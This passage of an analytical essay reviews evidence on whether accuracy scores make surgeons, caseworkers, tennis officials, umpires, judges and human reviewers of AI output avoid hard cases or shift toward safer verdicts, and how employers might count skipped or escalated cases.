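New Jersey provides a later test because it started its programme when other regions either already had one or had none. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* compared death rates after bypass among Medicare patients in several regions between 1994 and 1999. Adjusted death rates fell significantly in New Jersey and stayed about the same everywhere else. The timing suggests that starting to score surgeons helps. But this is one state, these programmes often combined publication with other efforts to improve surgery, and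 death rates after bypass leave out patients who never had the operation.

### Which surgeons take the riskiest patients

High-risk bypass patients in New York tended to have slightly better surgeons than lower-risk patients, according to *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*, a US government summary of a study by Glance, Dick and colleagues (2008). If good surgeons were protecting their records, they might have left the riskiest patients to weaker colleagues. The study covered more than 50,000 patients and 189 surgeons between 1997 and 1999. On average, the surgeons of patients with a 15% risk of dying had an observed-to-expected death ratio 0.034 lower than the surgeons of patients with a 5% risk, or about three fewer deaths for every 100 that the model predicted. High-risk patients also tended to get better surgeons than other patients at the same hospital.

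This is good evidence against the claim that New York's best surgeons were leaving the hardest operations to others. It can't show whether scoring changed anything, because the state was scoring every surgeon throughout those three years. The sorting might have been stronger before scoring began. The study also includes only people who had surgery, so it leaves out any patient whom every surgeon refused.

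The result also does not rule out avoidance by weaker surgeons. Dranove and colleagues predicted that mediocre surgeons would have the most to gain from refusing difficult patients, and if those patients then went to better surgeons, the records would show the same pattern that Glance and colleagues found. Supporters can reply that a patient who moves from a weak surgeon to a strong one benefits, whatever the weak surgeon's motive, and that this is not avoidance in the sense that matters here. A flaw in the risk model could also produce the pattern. If the model predicted too many deaths among the sickest patients, surgeons who operated on many of them would look better than they were.

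An employer could copy the method by checking whether the best moderators decide a larger or smaller share of the hardest posts. It would need to measure difficulty separately from the moderators' results and include the posts nobody decided.

### Heart surgery in England

British surgeons had several years' warning that their results would become public. In 2001, an inquiry into events at Bristol Royal Infirmary recommended that patients be able to see results for hospitals and their consultant units. That same year, Dr Foster, a health information organisation, published hospitals' death rates after bypass surgery. *The Guardian* published rates for individual surgeons in March 2005 after a freedom of information request.

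Bridgewater and colleagues studied 25,730 bypass patients in the four public hospitals that did this surgery in north-west England, comparing the four years before April 2001 with the four years after. Between the first and last years of the study, the death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, while the rate predicted by EuroSCORE, a European risk model, rose from 3.0% to 3.5%. The average number of high-risk patients having surgery each year rose from 449 before publication to 547 after. The number in the highest-risk group barely changed, from 41 a year to 47.

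On these figures, surgeons were not turning away the sickest patients in large numbers. But the researchers had no data on the patients surgeons refused, and there may have been quite a few. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes a British unit where 12.8% of referred patients never had the operation, two-thirds of them because surgeons thought it too risky. Many of those refused had a low predicted risk under EuroSCORE, so the surgeons were relying on their own judgement as well as the model.

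The refused patients in that unit were more likely than others to have had heart surgery before and to have a weak left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Among surgical patients in north-west England, previous bypass surgery and very weak hearts became less common, while many other risk factors became more common. This could mean that surgeons had become more selective about patients they particularly feared operating on. It could equally reflect the spread of stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, which let cardiologists treat some complicated patients without surgery. Bridgewater and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

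The study ended as surgeons' own scores came out, so it mostly measures how surgeons behaved when their hospitals' scores were public and they expected their own to follow. If the surgeons in the Newsnight survey were right that avoidance had begun by 2000, the "before" years already include some avoidance, and the comparison would understate the effect.

The four hospitals had been collecting results and giving them to their doctors since 1997, and Bridgewater and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this feedback and how much from publication. They cite evidence from American programmes, including one in northern New England, that structured feedback lowers death rates without publication. This evidence gives some support for keeping moderators' scores private and using them only as feedback.

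### Counting every bowel cancer patient

The strongest evidence that scoring need not cause avoidance comes from bowel cancer surgery. In June 2013, England began to publish individual surgeons' death rates after planned operations for the disease. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) used records of 111,431 patients diagnosed with bowel cancer, including those who never had an operation. If surgeons had started turning people away, the share of patients who had major surgery should have fallen.

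| | Before publication | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Major operations that hospitals recorded as urgent or emergency | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Average predicted risk of death, planned operations | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Died within 90 days of a planned operation | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Died within 90 days of an urgent or emergency operation | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| Died within six months of diagnosis, no major surgery | 32.6% | 32.1% |

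After the scores came out, surgeons operated on the same share of patients, with the same average recorded risk. Deaths after planned operations were already falling, but they began to fall faster. Vallance and colleagues also found no sign that surgeons were sending more patients to other hospitals or choosing safer, less ambitious operations for rectal cancer. Yet almost all of the 293 English bowel surgeons who answered a survey worried that colleagues might avoid high-risk patients. This is the clearest example of the gap that supporters of scoring describe between surveys and records.

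These figures don't rule out some avoidance. They are statistically compatible with a fall in the surgery rate of up to about 0.7 percentage points, or a little over 300 patients. If those patients had looked risky on paper, the average predicted risk should have dropped, but surgeons could have refused people who seemed frail only in person. If they refused 300 such people, each with a 15% risk of dying after surgery, that would have prevented about 45 deaths after surgery. There were about 180 fewer deaths than the old death rate would have produced, so even this much avoidance would explain only a quarter of the fall, unless surgeons also replaced the frail patients with healthier ones.

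The share of planned operations on patients whose cancer had spread did fall, from 9.6% to 7.2%, as critics would expect. Vallance and colleagues point out that it was also falling in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. In 2013 the audit had also changed how it recorded the spread of cancer, and the records became less complete.

It is less certain that publication caused the fall in deaths. Scores were published throughout England, so the closest comparison group is emergency patients, whose operations did not count towards the scores. Their death rate did not change, which suggests that surgeons and their teams made a particular effort with the operations that counted. But hospitals were also adopting better ways to prepare patients for planned surgery and help them recover, which can do little for emergency patients. Vallance and colleagues think that publication may have prompted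 whole teams to take more care over preparation, but acknowledge that other changes in planned surgery may have contributed.

A clinician who reviews insurance denials could respond to a score similarly, by reading more of the file or consulting a colleague. A moderator with a few seconds for each post has much less time to prepare, and might not improve unless the employer also allowed more. A risk model also adjusted English bowel surgeons' scores for patients' age, other illnesses and cancer stage, so the surgeons' lack of avoidance is weak evidence about reviewers whose employers treat every case as equally hard.

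### Losing patients or losing face

Scores could improve surgery simply because poorly rated surgeons lose business. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004), in *Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities*, tested for this loss of business among 13,078 Medicare patients who had bypass surgery in New York in 1991 and 1992. They first estimated how much of each surgeon's death rate patients and their doctors could have guessed from other information, such as the surgeon's hospital and years of experience. The rest was new information when the state published it. Before publication, this unguessed part had no significant effect on which surgeon a patient chose. Afterwards, a death rate one percentage point higher than people could have guessed reduced the surgeon's odds of being chosen by about 6%.

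Over a longer period, the effect on hospitals seems to have been small. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* describes work by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein, who examined New York's results from 1989 to 2002 and found that neither good nor bad reports changed hospitals' share of patients. In *'Managed competition'* (1997), Mark Chassin, a professor of health policy, credited New York's improvement to peer pressure and the health department's own efforts.

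Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, tried to measure financial and intrinsic motives separately among heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. Surgeons can lose patients over a poor report card, and how many they lose depends on how strongly patients react to ratings. Report cards also show surgeons how they compare with their peers, and some learn that they rank lower than they thought. Kolstad found that surgeons responded about four times as strongly to this new information as to the financial incentive.

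This is the best support for the idea that professionals want to be good at their work. It also suggests that an employer might get most of the benefit without attaching money to the score. But a surgeon who takes that much pride in a ranking has a reason to avoid patients who might lower it, even with no income at stake. And a moderator will learn from a low score only if it seems fair, which it won't if they believe the quality team misread the post.

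Scores can also raise the average by driving out the weakest people. In Jha and Epstein's data, 20% of the surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass operations in New York after a report card came out, compared with 5% of the rest. Patients of the worst tenth of surgeons had twice the risk-adjusted death rate of patients of the best tenth, so some of these departures probably saved lives. But of 25 departed surgeons whom the researchers traced, nine were still doing bypass operations elsewhere, according to MDedge. Ten of the 18 who answered questions said the report card had not influenced their decision.

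An employer can dismiss low-scoring reviewers far more easily than New York could get rid of surgeons. Dismissing them improves decisions only if they are the less skilled reviewers. A firm that used scores that weren't adjusted for difficulty could lose moderators like Aman, who had to judge ambiguous posts about the war in Tigray, and keep others who had seen only easy posts.

### Caseworkers who preferred hard cases

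People can have strong preferences about which cases they take even before their work is scored, though the argument about avoidance usually assumes they don't. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) found such preferences among caseworkers in American job training. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, local training centres earned extra money if more of their trainees found work and earned good wages. Critics expected caseworkers to "cream-skim" by accepting applicants who would have found jobs anyway.

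Heckman and colleagues had data on everyone who applied to one centre over two years, including the people it rejected. The caseworkers preferred to accept the least employable applicants. The researchers suggest that the performance standard may have counteracted this preference rather than distorted neutral choices.

This result is also consistent with the critics' view of scoring. If the standard conflicted with the caseworkers' preference, it gave them a reason to choose easier cases, as the theory of avoidance predicts, and they resisted. Nobody can tell how many hard-to-employ people the centre would have taken without the standard, because there was no period in which it did not apply. The money also went to the centre rather than to the caseworker who made the choice, so a caseworker had less to lose than a moderator whose own bonus is at risk.

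The people in most need may not be those who gain most from training, and Heckman, Smith and Taber found only weak evidence that caseworkers were choosing people who would gain more. A later paper on the same programme, *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), found that centres responded to the standards but that cream-skimming made little difference to the programme's efficiency. It also found that the short-term results used to judge centres were only weakly related to the long-term effect of training, so a centre could score well without helping people much.

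The effect of scoring on reviewers of AI depends partly on which cases they would choose if nobody scored them. A specialist who enjoys difficult posts may keep taking them even if doing so slightly lowers their score. The people who graded student answers in Faas and colleagues' workshop were not scored, and some of them still leaned towards the easy tests. For reviewers like that, an accuracy score would reinforce an existing preference.

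### A bonus for checking AI-written sentences

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, is the closest test on people who check AI output. The researchers recruited people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate, and marked their answers against the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. They had also built an AI fact-checker to judge the same sentences, and they report how a bonus affected people's judgments of the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about. The AI was right on about 60% of those.

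Some reviewers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. Among people who worked without help from the AI, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. These sentences were also harder for people, so the bonus seems to have helped most on hard cases. Reviewers who could earn it also seem to have worked more slowly, which is consistent with more careful checking.

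The evidence for that improvement is weak. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 20 if the bonus did nothing, and the researchers made several such comparisons. Based on the overall figures, accuracy on the other sentences also appears to have fallen slightly, from 71% to about 70%. Practice seems to have improved accuracy more than the bonus did. In a later round without a bonus, reviewers from the same pool, many of them more experienced by then, were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences.

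The bonus did even less for people who could see the AI fact-checker's work. Among those who saw only its search results and selected evidence, accuracy was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Those who saw its reasoning and verdict still made mistakes by following it, with or without the bonus. Most people who review AI at work see its decision, so this result gives reason to doubt that an accuracy bonus would make them more independent. The sentences also date from late 2023 and early 2024, and newer systems' mistakes may be harder to spot.

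The 80% threshold creates some odd incentives. Someone who is right 67% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting at least five out of six ratings right and earning the bonus. Over 36 ratings, roughly the average number in the main experiments, the chance falls to about 6%, so they would do best to stop early after a lucky start. Someone who is right 95% of the time will almost certainly get the bonus and has little reason to try harder. We can't tell from this experiment whether a bonus that rose with each correct answer would have had a larger or smaller effect.

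Reviewers could also skip a sentence or answer that they couldn't confidently assess it, although the researchers asked them to try to avoid both. The paper doesn't say whether people skipped more when they could earn the bonus. If they did, some of the apparent improvement on hard sentences would come from avoidance. But to raise their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% by skipping alone, they would have had to skip a third of the hard sentences, even if they would have done no better than a coin toss on the ones they skipped.

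The same effect could arise more easily if people admitted doubt less often. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so anyone who wanted the bonus was better off guessing. If people without the bonus had given that answer on about 11% of the hard sentences, and people with the bonus had guessed instead and been right half the time, that alone would account for the whole gain, without the reviewers knowing any more. Many moderators face a similar choice every day because they have to give a verdict on whatever comes next.

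## The case that reviewers who cannot refuse cases change their verdicts instead

Reviewers like Aman, who had to judge posts about the war in Tigray, cannot turn a case away as a nervous surgeon can. People who hold the third position argue that a score still pushes these reviewers towards whichever verdict is less likely to be found wrong, or less unpleasant to defend if it is.

An employer could easily miss this change in verdicts. The reviewer decides every case, so the log contains no refusals or escalations, and overall accuracy may stay the same while one kind of mistake replaces another. The best evidence comes from tennis and baseball, where officials have to rule on every ball.

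### How unequal penalties move a verdict

Suppose an AI system proposes to remove a post, and a moderator must either approve or reject the removal. The moderator thinks there is a chance *p* that the post breaks no rules. If wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly keeping one up, the moderator should reject the removal whenever *p* is above 50%.

Now suppose the employer deducts one mark for every mistake it discovers. Appeals from users expose 60% of wrongful removals, but spot checks find only 20% of the harmful posts that moderators leave up. On average, the moderator loses 0.6 × *p* marks by signing off and 0.2 × (1 − *p*) by rejecting. Rejecting loses fewer marks whenever *p* is above 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. More generally, if a reviewer loses an average of *a* marks for a wrong sign-off and *b* for a wrong rejection, the reviewer does best to reject whenever *p* is above *b*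 ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If the moderator sees ten posts that each have a 30% chance of being innocent, approving all ten removals will, on average, take down three innocent posts and lose 1.8 marks. Rejecting all ten will, on average, leave seven harmful posts up but lose only 1.4. The moderator therefore scores better by making more than twice as many mistakes. If the employer checked only removals, rejecting every one would be the safest way for the moderator to protect their score.

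Penalties don't change the verdict when the moderator is nearly certain. Someone who thinks a post is 95% likely to be innocent will reject its removal under either rule. The penalties therefore distort verdicts in the hard cases, which are also the cases reviewers tend to avoid.

Unequal penalties can also be right. An employer may want moderators to remove a suspected image of child abuse even if they are only 20% sure, because leaving up a real one would do much more harm than removing an innocent one. Unequal penalties become a problem when they depend on which mistakes are discovered rather than on how much harm the mistakes do.

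### Tennis before and after Hawk-Eye

Tennis officials call balls in or out. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge these calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed and shows the result on a stadium screen. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when it fails.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's matches, 109 from before players could challenge calls and 589 from after. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some of the earlier tournaments, so the researchers could compare officials' calls with its recordings in both periods. Hawk-Eye's makers put its average error at 3.6 mm. The researchers also reconstructed each original call, so their figures show what officials decided before any correction.

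| Where the ball landed | Change in wrong calls under Hawk-Eye review |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line (wrong "in" calls) | up 8.6 points |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line (wrong "out" calls) | down 4.1 points, not significant alone |
| 20 to 40 mm inside the line (wrong "out" calls) | down 7.7 points |
| Anywhere within 100 mm of the line | down 1.1 points, not significant |

Points are percentage points, adjusted for differences between the matches. Officials became more likely to call a close ball in. Before review, they wrongly called in about 25% of balls that landed just outside the line, so a rise of 8.6 points is large. The 14.5-point contrast between balls just outside the line and balls just inside it would arise by chance about three times in 100. It shrinks to 10.2 points and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only tournaments that the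 researchers observed in both periods.

Earlier versions of this paper gave more weight to a fall in officials' overall error rate, and *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of baseball umpires, still describes it that way. The main finding of the November 2026 version is that one kind of mistake partly replaced another.

Almog and colleagues attribute the direction of the change to what happens after a successful challenge. If an official wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and the correction normally settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so once it is overturned, the chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute that ruling too.

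The chance of being corrected would have pushed officials the other way, toward calling more balls out. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. By the formula above, "in" was the safer choice only if officials found a corrected "out" call more than one and a half times as unpleasant as a corrected "in" call. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how unpleasant officials find either.

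Officials' later calls in the same match support the explanation. They called more close balls in after a challenge overturned an "out" call, and more out after one overturned an "in" call. The shift toward calling balls in was stronger, by about nine percentage points for each extra correction.

But officials may also have learned that they had been too quick to call balls out. For every 100 balls near the line, they made 8.3 wrong "out" calls and 5.6 wrong "in" calls before review was introduced, and about 6.3 and 6.2 afterwards. Learning alone should also have made their closest calls more accurate, but on serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points. Learning and fear of a dispute probably both played a part.

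The change was clearest in the early rounds. From the quarter-finals onwards, where tournaments tend to use their best officials, the researchers found no significant change at any distance from the line. They point to similar evidence from radiology, where less skilled doctors diagnosed pneumonia in more healthy patients because missing a real case is worse. If reviewers of AI behave the same way, those who find cases hardest to judge will favour the safe verdict most.

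A shift like this can also change how much a review system helps. In the tennis data, review left about nine wrong calls per 100 close balls, compared with 14 without it. But if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, review would help less than an organisation would predict if it assumed that officials would keep making the same decisions. In moderation, the harm from different mistakes can easily vary by that much, since leaving up a credible threat of violence is far worse than removing a holiday photograph.

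These officials were not scored on accuracy the way moderators are. Hawk-Eye results did not count in their formal assessments for the first couple of years, so the pressure came from being corrected in front of a crowd.

### Baseball umpires

Major League Baseball began using a tracking system in 2003 to assess umpires' ball and strike calls. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate must call it a strike if it crosses an area called the strike zone and a ball if it doesn't.

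According to FanGraphs' *We May Never Find Out How Good Umpires Can Be*, umpires' accuracy rose every year from 2008 to 2022, from 81.3% to 92.4%. On pitches near the edge of the strike zone, it rose from 66.2% to 80.9%. Umpires could not have achieved this by choosing easier pitches, so the rise is good evidence for the second position, that scoring improves decisions.

Some of the improvement came from replacing umpires. The ten who retired before the 2023 season averaged 91.7% accuracy over their recorded careers, while their ten replacements averaged 93.8%, and younger umpires could not reach the major leagues unless the tracking system rated them highly. But individual umpires also improved in about two-thirds of the pairs of consecutive seasons that FanGraphs examined. Better training could account for part of the rise, since there was no league with unscored umpires for comparison.

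Umpires had been much better at recognising balls than strikes, and their accuracy improved more on strikes. They therefore called more strikes, which contributed to a fall in scoring.

For two decades, the league allowed umpires a margin of 2 inches on either side of the zone's edge when it graded them. In 2025, a new labour agreement cut this to three-quarters of an inch. CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* (2025), citing The Athletic, reports that umpires called fewer strikes at the edges in the first month of the season, though the overall difference was less than one pitch per game. By a different measure from FanGraphs', just over 88% of calls were correct, the highest figure since that measure began in 2015.

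The new margin was as strict about wrong balls as about wrong strikes, yet the calls moved in one direction, probably because umpires had been calling strikes on many pitches slightly outside the zone. A strike call on a pitch an inch outside didn't count as a mistake under the old rule, but it did under the new one. In this case, changing their verdicts made the umpires more accurate.

The league went further in 2026 and let players challenge calls. Each team starts with two challenges, and a camera system called ABS decides each one in public. In one early game, players challenged eight of an umpire's calls and won six, including two in a row on strikes that would have put the same batter out (Front Office Sports, 2026). "Everybody sees it," said one team's manager. Over the full season, ABS overturned 54% of challenged calls (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS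 debut*).

Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million calls made between 2015 and August 2026, measuring separately where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone and how consistently they applied it. An umpire who gets better at seeing pitches should apply the edge more consistently, while one who only becomes more reluctant to call strikes will draw it further in. In 2026, the edge moved inwards by more than expected from the earlier trend, while consistency stayed close to its trend.

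Most of the gain came from calling fewer wrong strikes. For four-seam fastballs near the edge, umpires called strikes on 25% of pitches outside the zone, compared with an average of 42% between 2015 and 2025. Their rate of wrong balls stayed at about 15%. With changeups, a slower pitch, wrong strikes halved but wrong balls rose from 13% to 18%.

The pattern of challenges suggests that umpires were not retreating to the safer verdict. The fielding team, which gains from a strike, was more likely to challenge a clearly wrong ball call than the batting team was to challenge a clearly wrong strike call, so an umpire trying to avoid public corrections should have called more strikes, not fewer. The league also introduced a new definition of the strike zone in the same season. Lee and colleagues tried to allow for this, but every umpire got the new zone and the challenges together, so no comparison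 can fully separate their effects.

After ABS changed a ball to a strike, the umpire was more likely to call strikes at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game. Changing a strike to a ball had a smaller opposite effect, which could have been due to chance. By the umpire's next game, neither effect was detectable. Almog and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Michopoulos and others, *Avoiding Being Caught*, which found that umpires' calls can shift within a game when one side is more likely to challenge.

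Umpires tended to avoid calls that would end a batter's turn long before players could challenge those calls. Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, examined over a million calls from 2009 to 2011. When a batter had two strikes and a third would put him out, umpires were less likely to call a strike, by up to 19 percentage points in the corners of the zone. When he had three balls and a fourth would give him first base, they were more likely to call a strike. The league was already grading umpires in those years, and the pattern was still visible in 2026.

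Scrutiny has reduced other biases. *Strike Three*, a study of race in umpiring, found that umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but only when scrutiny was low, such as in ballparks without computer monitoring or at poorly attended games. In Lee and colleagues' data, star batters' advantage also narrowed in 2026. When a reviewer is already biased, pressure to get calls right can make verdicts fairer.

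### Which verdict is easier to defend

American bail judges also have to decide the cases they are given. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can prove that a person kept in jail would have behaved well. Detention is therefore safer for the judge, even when release would be better for everyone else.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined what happened when Kentucky judges gained some protection from blame. The judges could already hear whether a simple algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The risk calculation stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

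Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about half relative to those for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for that requirement, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions near the high-risk cut-off to the recommendation itself. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though the algorithm could hardly have given judges any new information about them.

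Albright argues that the recommendation provided "reputational cover", since a judge who followed it could share the blame with the legislature. In the formula above, this makes a wrong release less harmful to the judge and moves the point at which the judge chooses jail. The data fit this account, but they don't measure blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's view, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason to disagree.

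Elections test the effect of pressure more directly, because the pressure rises and falls around a known date. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little. The judges probably hadn't learned something new about risk, since that would have kept affecting their decisions after the election.

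Reviewers under scrutiny may approve more of an AI system's output because they can blame the system if it is wrong, although agreeing with a machine can also look bad. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answers. A human evaluator's ratings determined which 30% would get another job at double the pay.

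Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They switched less even though Almog had told everyone that evaluators were to judge only how accurate a worker would be on the same task with the same AI help.

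Workers feared that following the AI would count against them, mainly because it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The fear was reasonable. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked colleagues down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. The raters' own pay depended on picking an accurate partner, so they had a financial reason to rate carefully.

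Of these studies, the one on the freelance platform is the closest to reviewing AI output, and it shows people giving up accuracy to look independent. Following the recommendation made a worker there look weak, whereas in Kentucky it made a decision easier to defend. To predict which way its reviewers will lean, an employer therefore has to know what their managers and the public are likely to criticise.

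### When the grader is an AI system

AI systems now check some moderators' decisions, and two recent experiments suggest that this affects people's work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people online to write captions for 20 pictures, with a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told some people that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would.

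People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters compared with 229 in the other group, and spent less time on each. Human and AI graders both rated their captions worse than others of the same length. They were also about twice as likely to paste in text, which suggests they used outside tools more. Both groups had the same criteria, so the difference came from what people assumed each grader would reward or notice.

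Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food charity. Among volunteers who cared less about the cause, those who expected an AI system to grade their message spent 11% to 14% less time on it than those who expected human graders, seemingly mainly because they doubted that an AI system could recognise a good message. Committed volunteers worked just as long either way. Paying for better messages increased effort overall, but neither payment nor telling volunteers that the AI would apply human-like criteria closed the gap.

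Neither experiment involved verdicts, so they can't show that AI grading pushes reviewers towards "approve" or "reject". They do suggest that scoring can fail in another way, because a moderator who thinks the grader can't tell a good decision from a bad one may put less thought into each post. But captions and appeals for money are matters of taste, and people may trust an AI system more to grade questions with clear answers.

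### From the tennis court to the moderation queue

Hawk-Eye shows within seconds where the ball landed, so it can expose either kind of wrong call. In tennis, the chances of correction for the two kinds were 34% and 22%. Reviewers of AI output often work without such a check, and one kind of mistake may be much more likely to be discovered than the other. If a clinician signs off an AI system's wrongful denial of treatment, the patient or doctor may appeal, but nobody complains if the clinician wrongly approves the treatment. Unless somebody audits approvals, the chance that a wrongful one is corrected could be close to zero, and the clinician would then be much more tempted to approve.

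Slower feedback could also weaken the effect. Tennis officials knew which call had been wrong and adjusted the next one, and baseball umpires' adjustments disappeared by the next game. A moderator who gets a single percentage at the end of the month may not know which verdicts lowered it. They might not change their verdicts at all, or might follow colleagues' guesses about what the quality team wants.

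Almog and colleagues expect their tennis result to apply mainly where the system that checks people is highly accurate. When a checker often makes mistakes, people can dispute its corrections or blame them on the machine. That may protect a moderator's pride, but even minor disagreements with automated quality checks could still affect the bonus of someone like Vivian in Nairobi. Moderators are not embarrassed in public as umpires are, but they may have more money at stake.

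Nobody seems to have measured whether accuracy scores change the verdicts of people who review AI output. Where reviewers can't refuse cases, scoring won't change which cases each of them sees, so an employer could test this by planting equal numbers of correct and incorrect AI decisions in the queue before and after it introduces a score. It would need to count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. If both fall, reviewers have become more accurate. If one falls while the other rises, they have probably moved towards a safer verdict, and their average accuracy might not change. The planted cases would need to be hard, since reviewers will decide obvious ones correctly whatever the penalties.

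## Whether skipped and escalated cases count in the score

Many reviewers can refuse or escalate at least some cases. Whether this raises their score depends on how the employer counts cases they didn't decide. An employer that scores moderators on a sample of their decisions leaves skipped posts out by default. TSPA's guide has no rule for counting refusals or escalations.

### Three ways to count a refusal

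Suppose a moderator receives 80 easy posts and 20 hard ones, and has a 98% chance of being right on each easy post and a 70% chance on each hard one. A moderator who decides all 100 will, on average, get 78.4 easy posts and 14 hard ones right, for a score of 92.4%.

If only decided cases count, refusing the hard posts raises the score to 98%. If a reviewer averages *A* over *n* cases and has a chance *p* of being right on one of them, refusing that case changes the expected average by (*A* − *p*) ÷ (*n* − 1). The expected score therefore rises whenever *p* is below *A*, even if the reviewer is better at that case than any colleague. Each such refusal raises the average, so other cases may then fall below it. In a queue where difficulty varies smoothly, someone who cared only about the percentage would keep refusing until just the easiest posts were left. A quota of posts per hour would limit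 these refusals.

An employer could instead count every refusal as an error. A moderator would then score best by always deciding, since even a 10% chance of being right is better than no chance. This removes the motive for avoidance but also penalises a moderator who sends a post to an expert. Google DeepMind's test of a fact-checking bonus used this rule. Transplant medicine has also tried scoring hospitals on what they refuse.

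The third option is to give part of a mark, *c*, for a refusal. Deciding earns *p* marks on average, so it scores higher than refusing only when *p* is greater than *c*. This is a version of Chow's rule, named after Chow, who studied machines that recognise patterns in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) say a system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Here an error loses one mark and a refusal loses 1 − *c*, which gives the same cut-off.

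| How refusals count | Score if the moderator decides all 100 | Score if the moderator refuses the 20 hard posts |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the score | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| Counted as errors | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| Earn 0.6 of a mark | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Earn 0.8 of a mark | 92.4% | 94.4% |

The moderator is equally skilled in every row. A similar change in the scoring rule can also change how AI systems rank. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems* compared six models that screened 2,729 studies for medical and other research reviews, and proposed a measure that counts appropriate deferral to a person as correct. The model that ranked first on a standard measure was among the weakest when confident errors counted against it. If an employer gave human reviewers full credit for every deferral, *c* would be 1, and the reviewers would score best by deferring every case they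 weren't certain about.

Many employers set an accuracy target instead of rewarding each extra point. Suppose the moderator needs 95% and only decided cases count. Refusing 11 of the hard posts leaves 89, and the moderator gets 84.7 of those right on average, or 95.2%. Refusing ten gives only 94.9%. Franc and colleagues proved that the way to meet a target error rate while refusing the fewest cases is to refuse the hardest first and stop once the target is met.

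Their result concerns average error, but a moderator's bonus depends on the score in a single month. If the employer checked every decision, this moderator's chance of reaching 95% would be about 19% after deciding all the posts, 57% after refusing 11, and 98% after refusing all 20. A moderator who badly needs the bonus therefore has reason to refuse many more posts than the averages suggest.

### When escalation is right

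None of these scores depends on who decides the case next. Suppose the first reviewer is right with probability *p* and the next with probability *q*. An error costs the organisation *L*, and the time and delay of passing the case on cost it *k*. Escalation prevents an average of (*q* − *p*) errors per case, so the organisation gains when (*q* − *p*)*L* is greater than *k*.

Suppose an error costs $40 and an escalation costs $4. If the moderator is right on 70% of hard posts and a specialist is right on 95%, escalating a hard post saves $10 in errors on average, which is more than the $4 it costs. If the next reviewer is right on only 75%, escalating saves just $2, so the moderator should decide the post. For a credible threat of violence, where a mistake might cost $400, escalating to that same reviewer saves $20 and is worth the $4.

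When only decided cases count, the moderator scores 98% in any of these situations by escalating the 20 hard posts. The specialist who receives them scores 95% and looks like the worse reviewer. If the same rule applies to the specialist, they also have a reason to refuse the hard posts.

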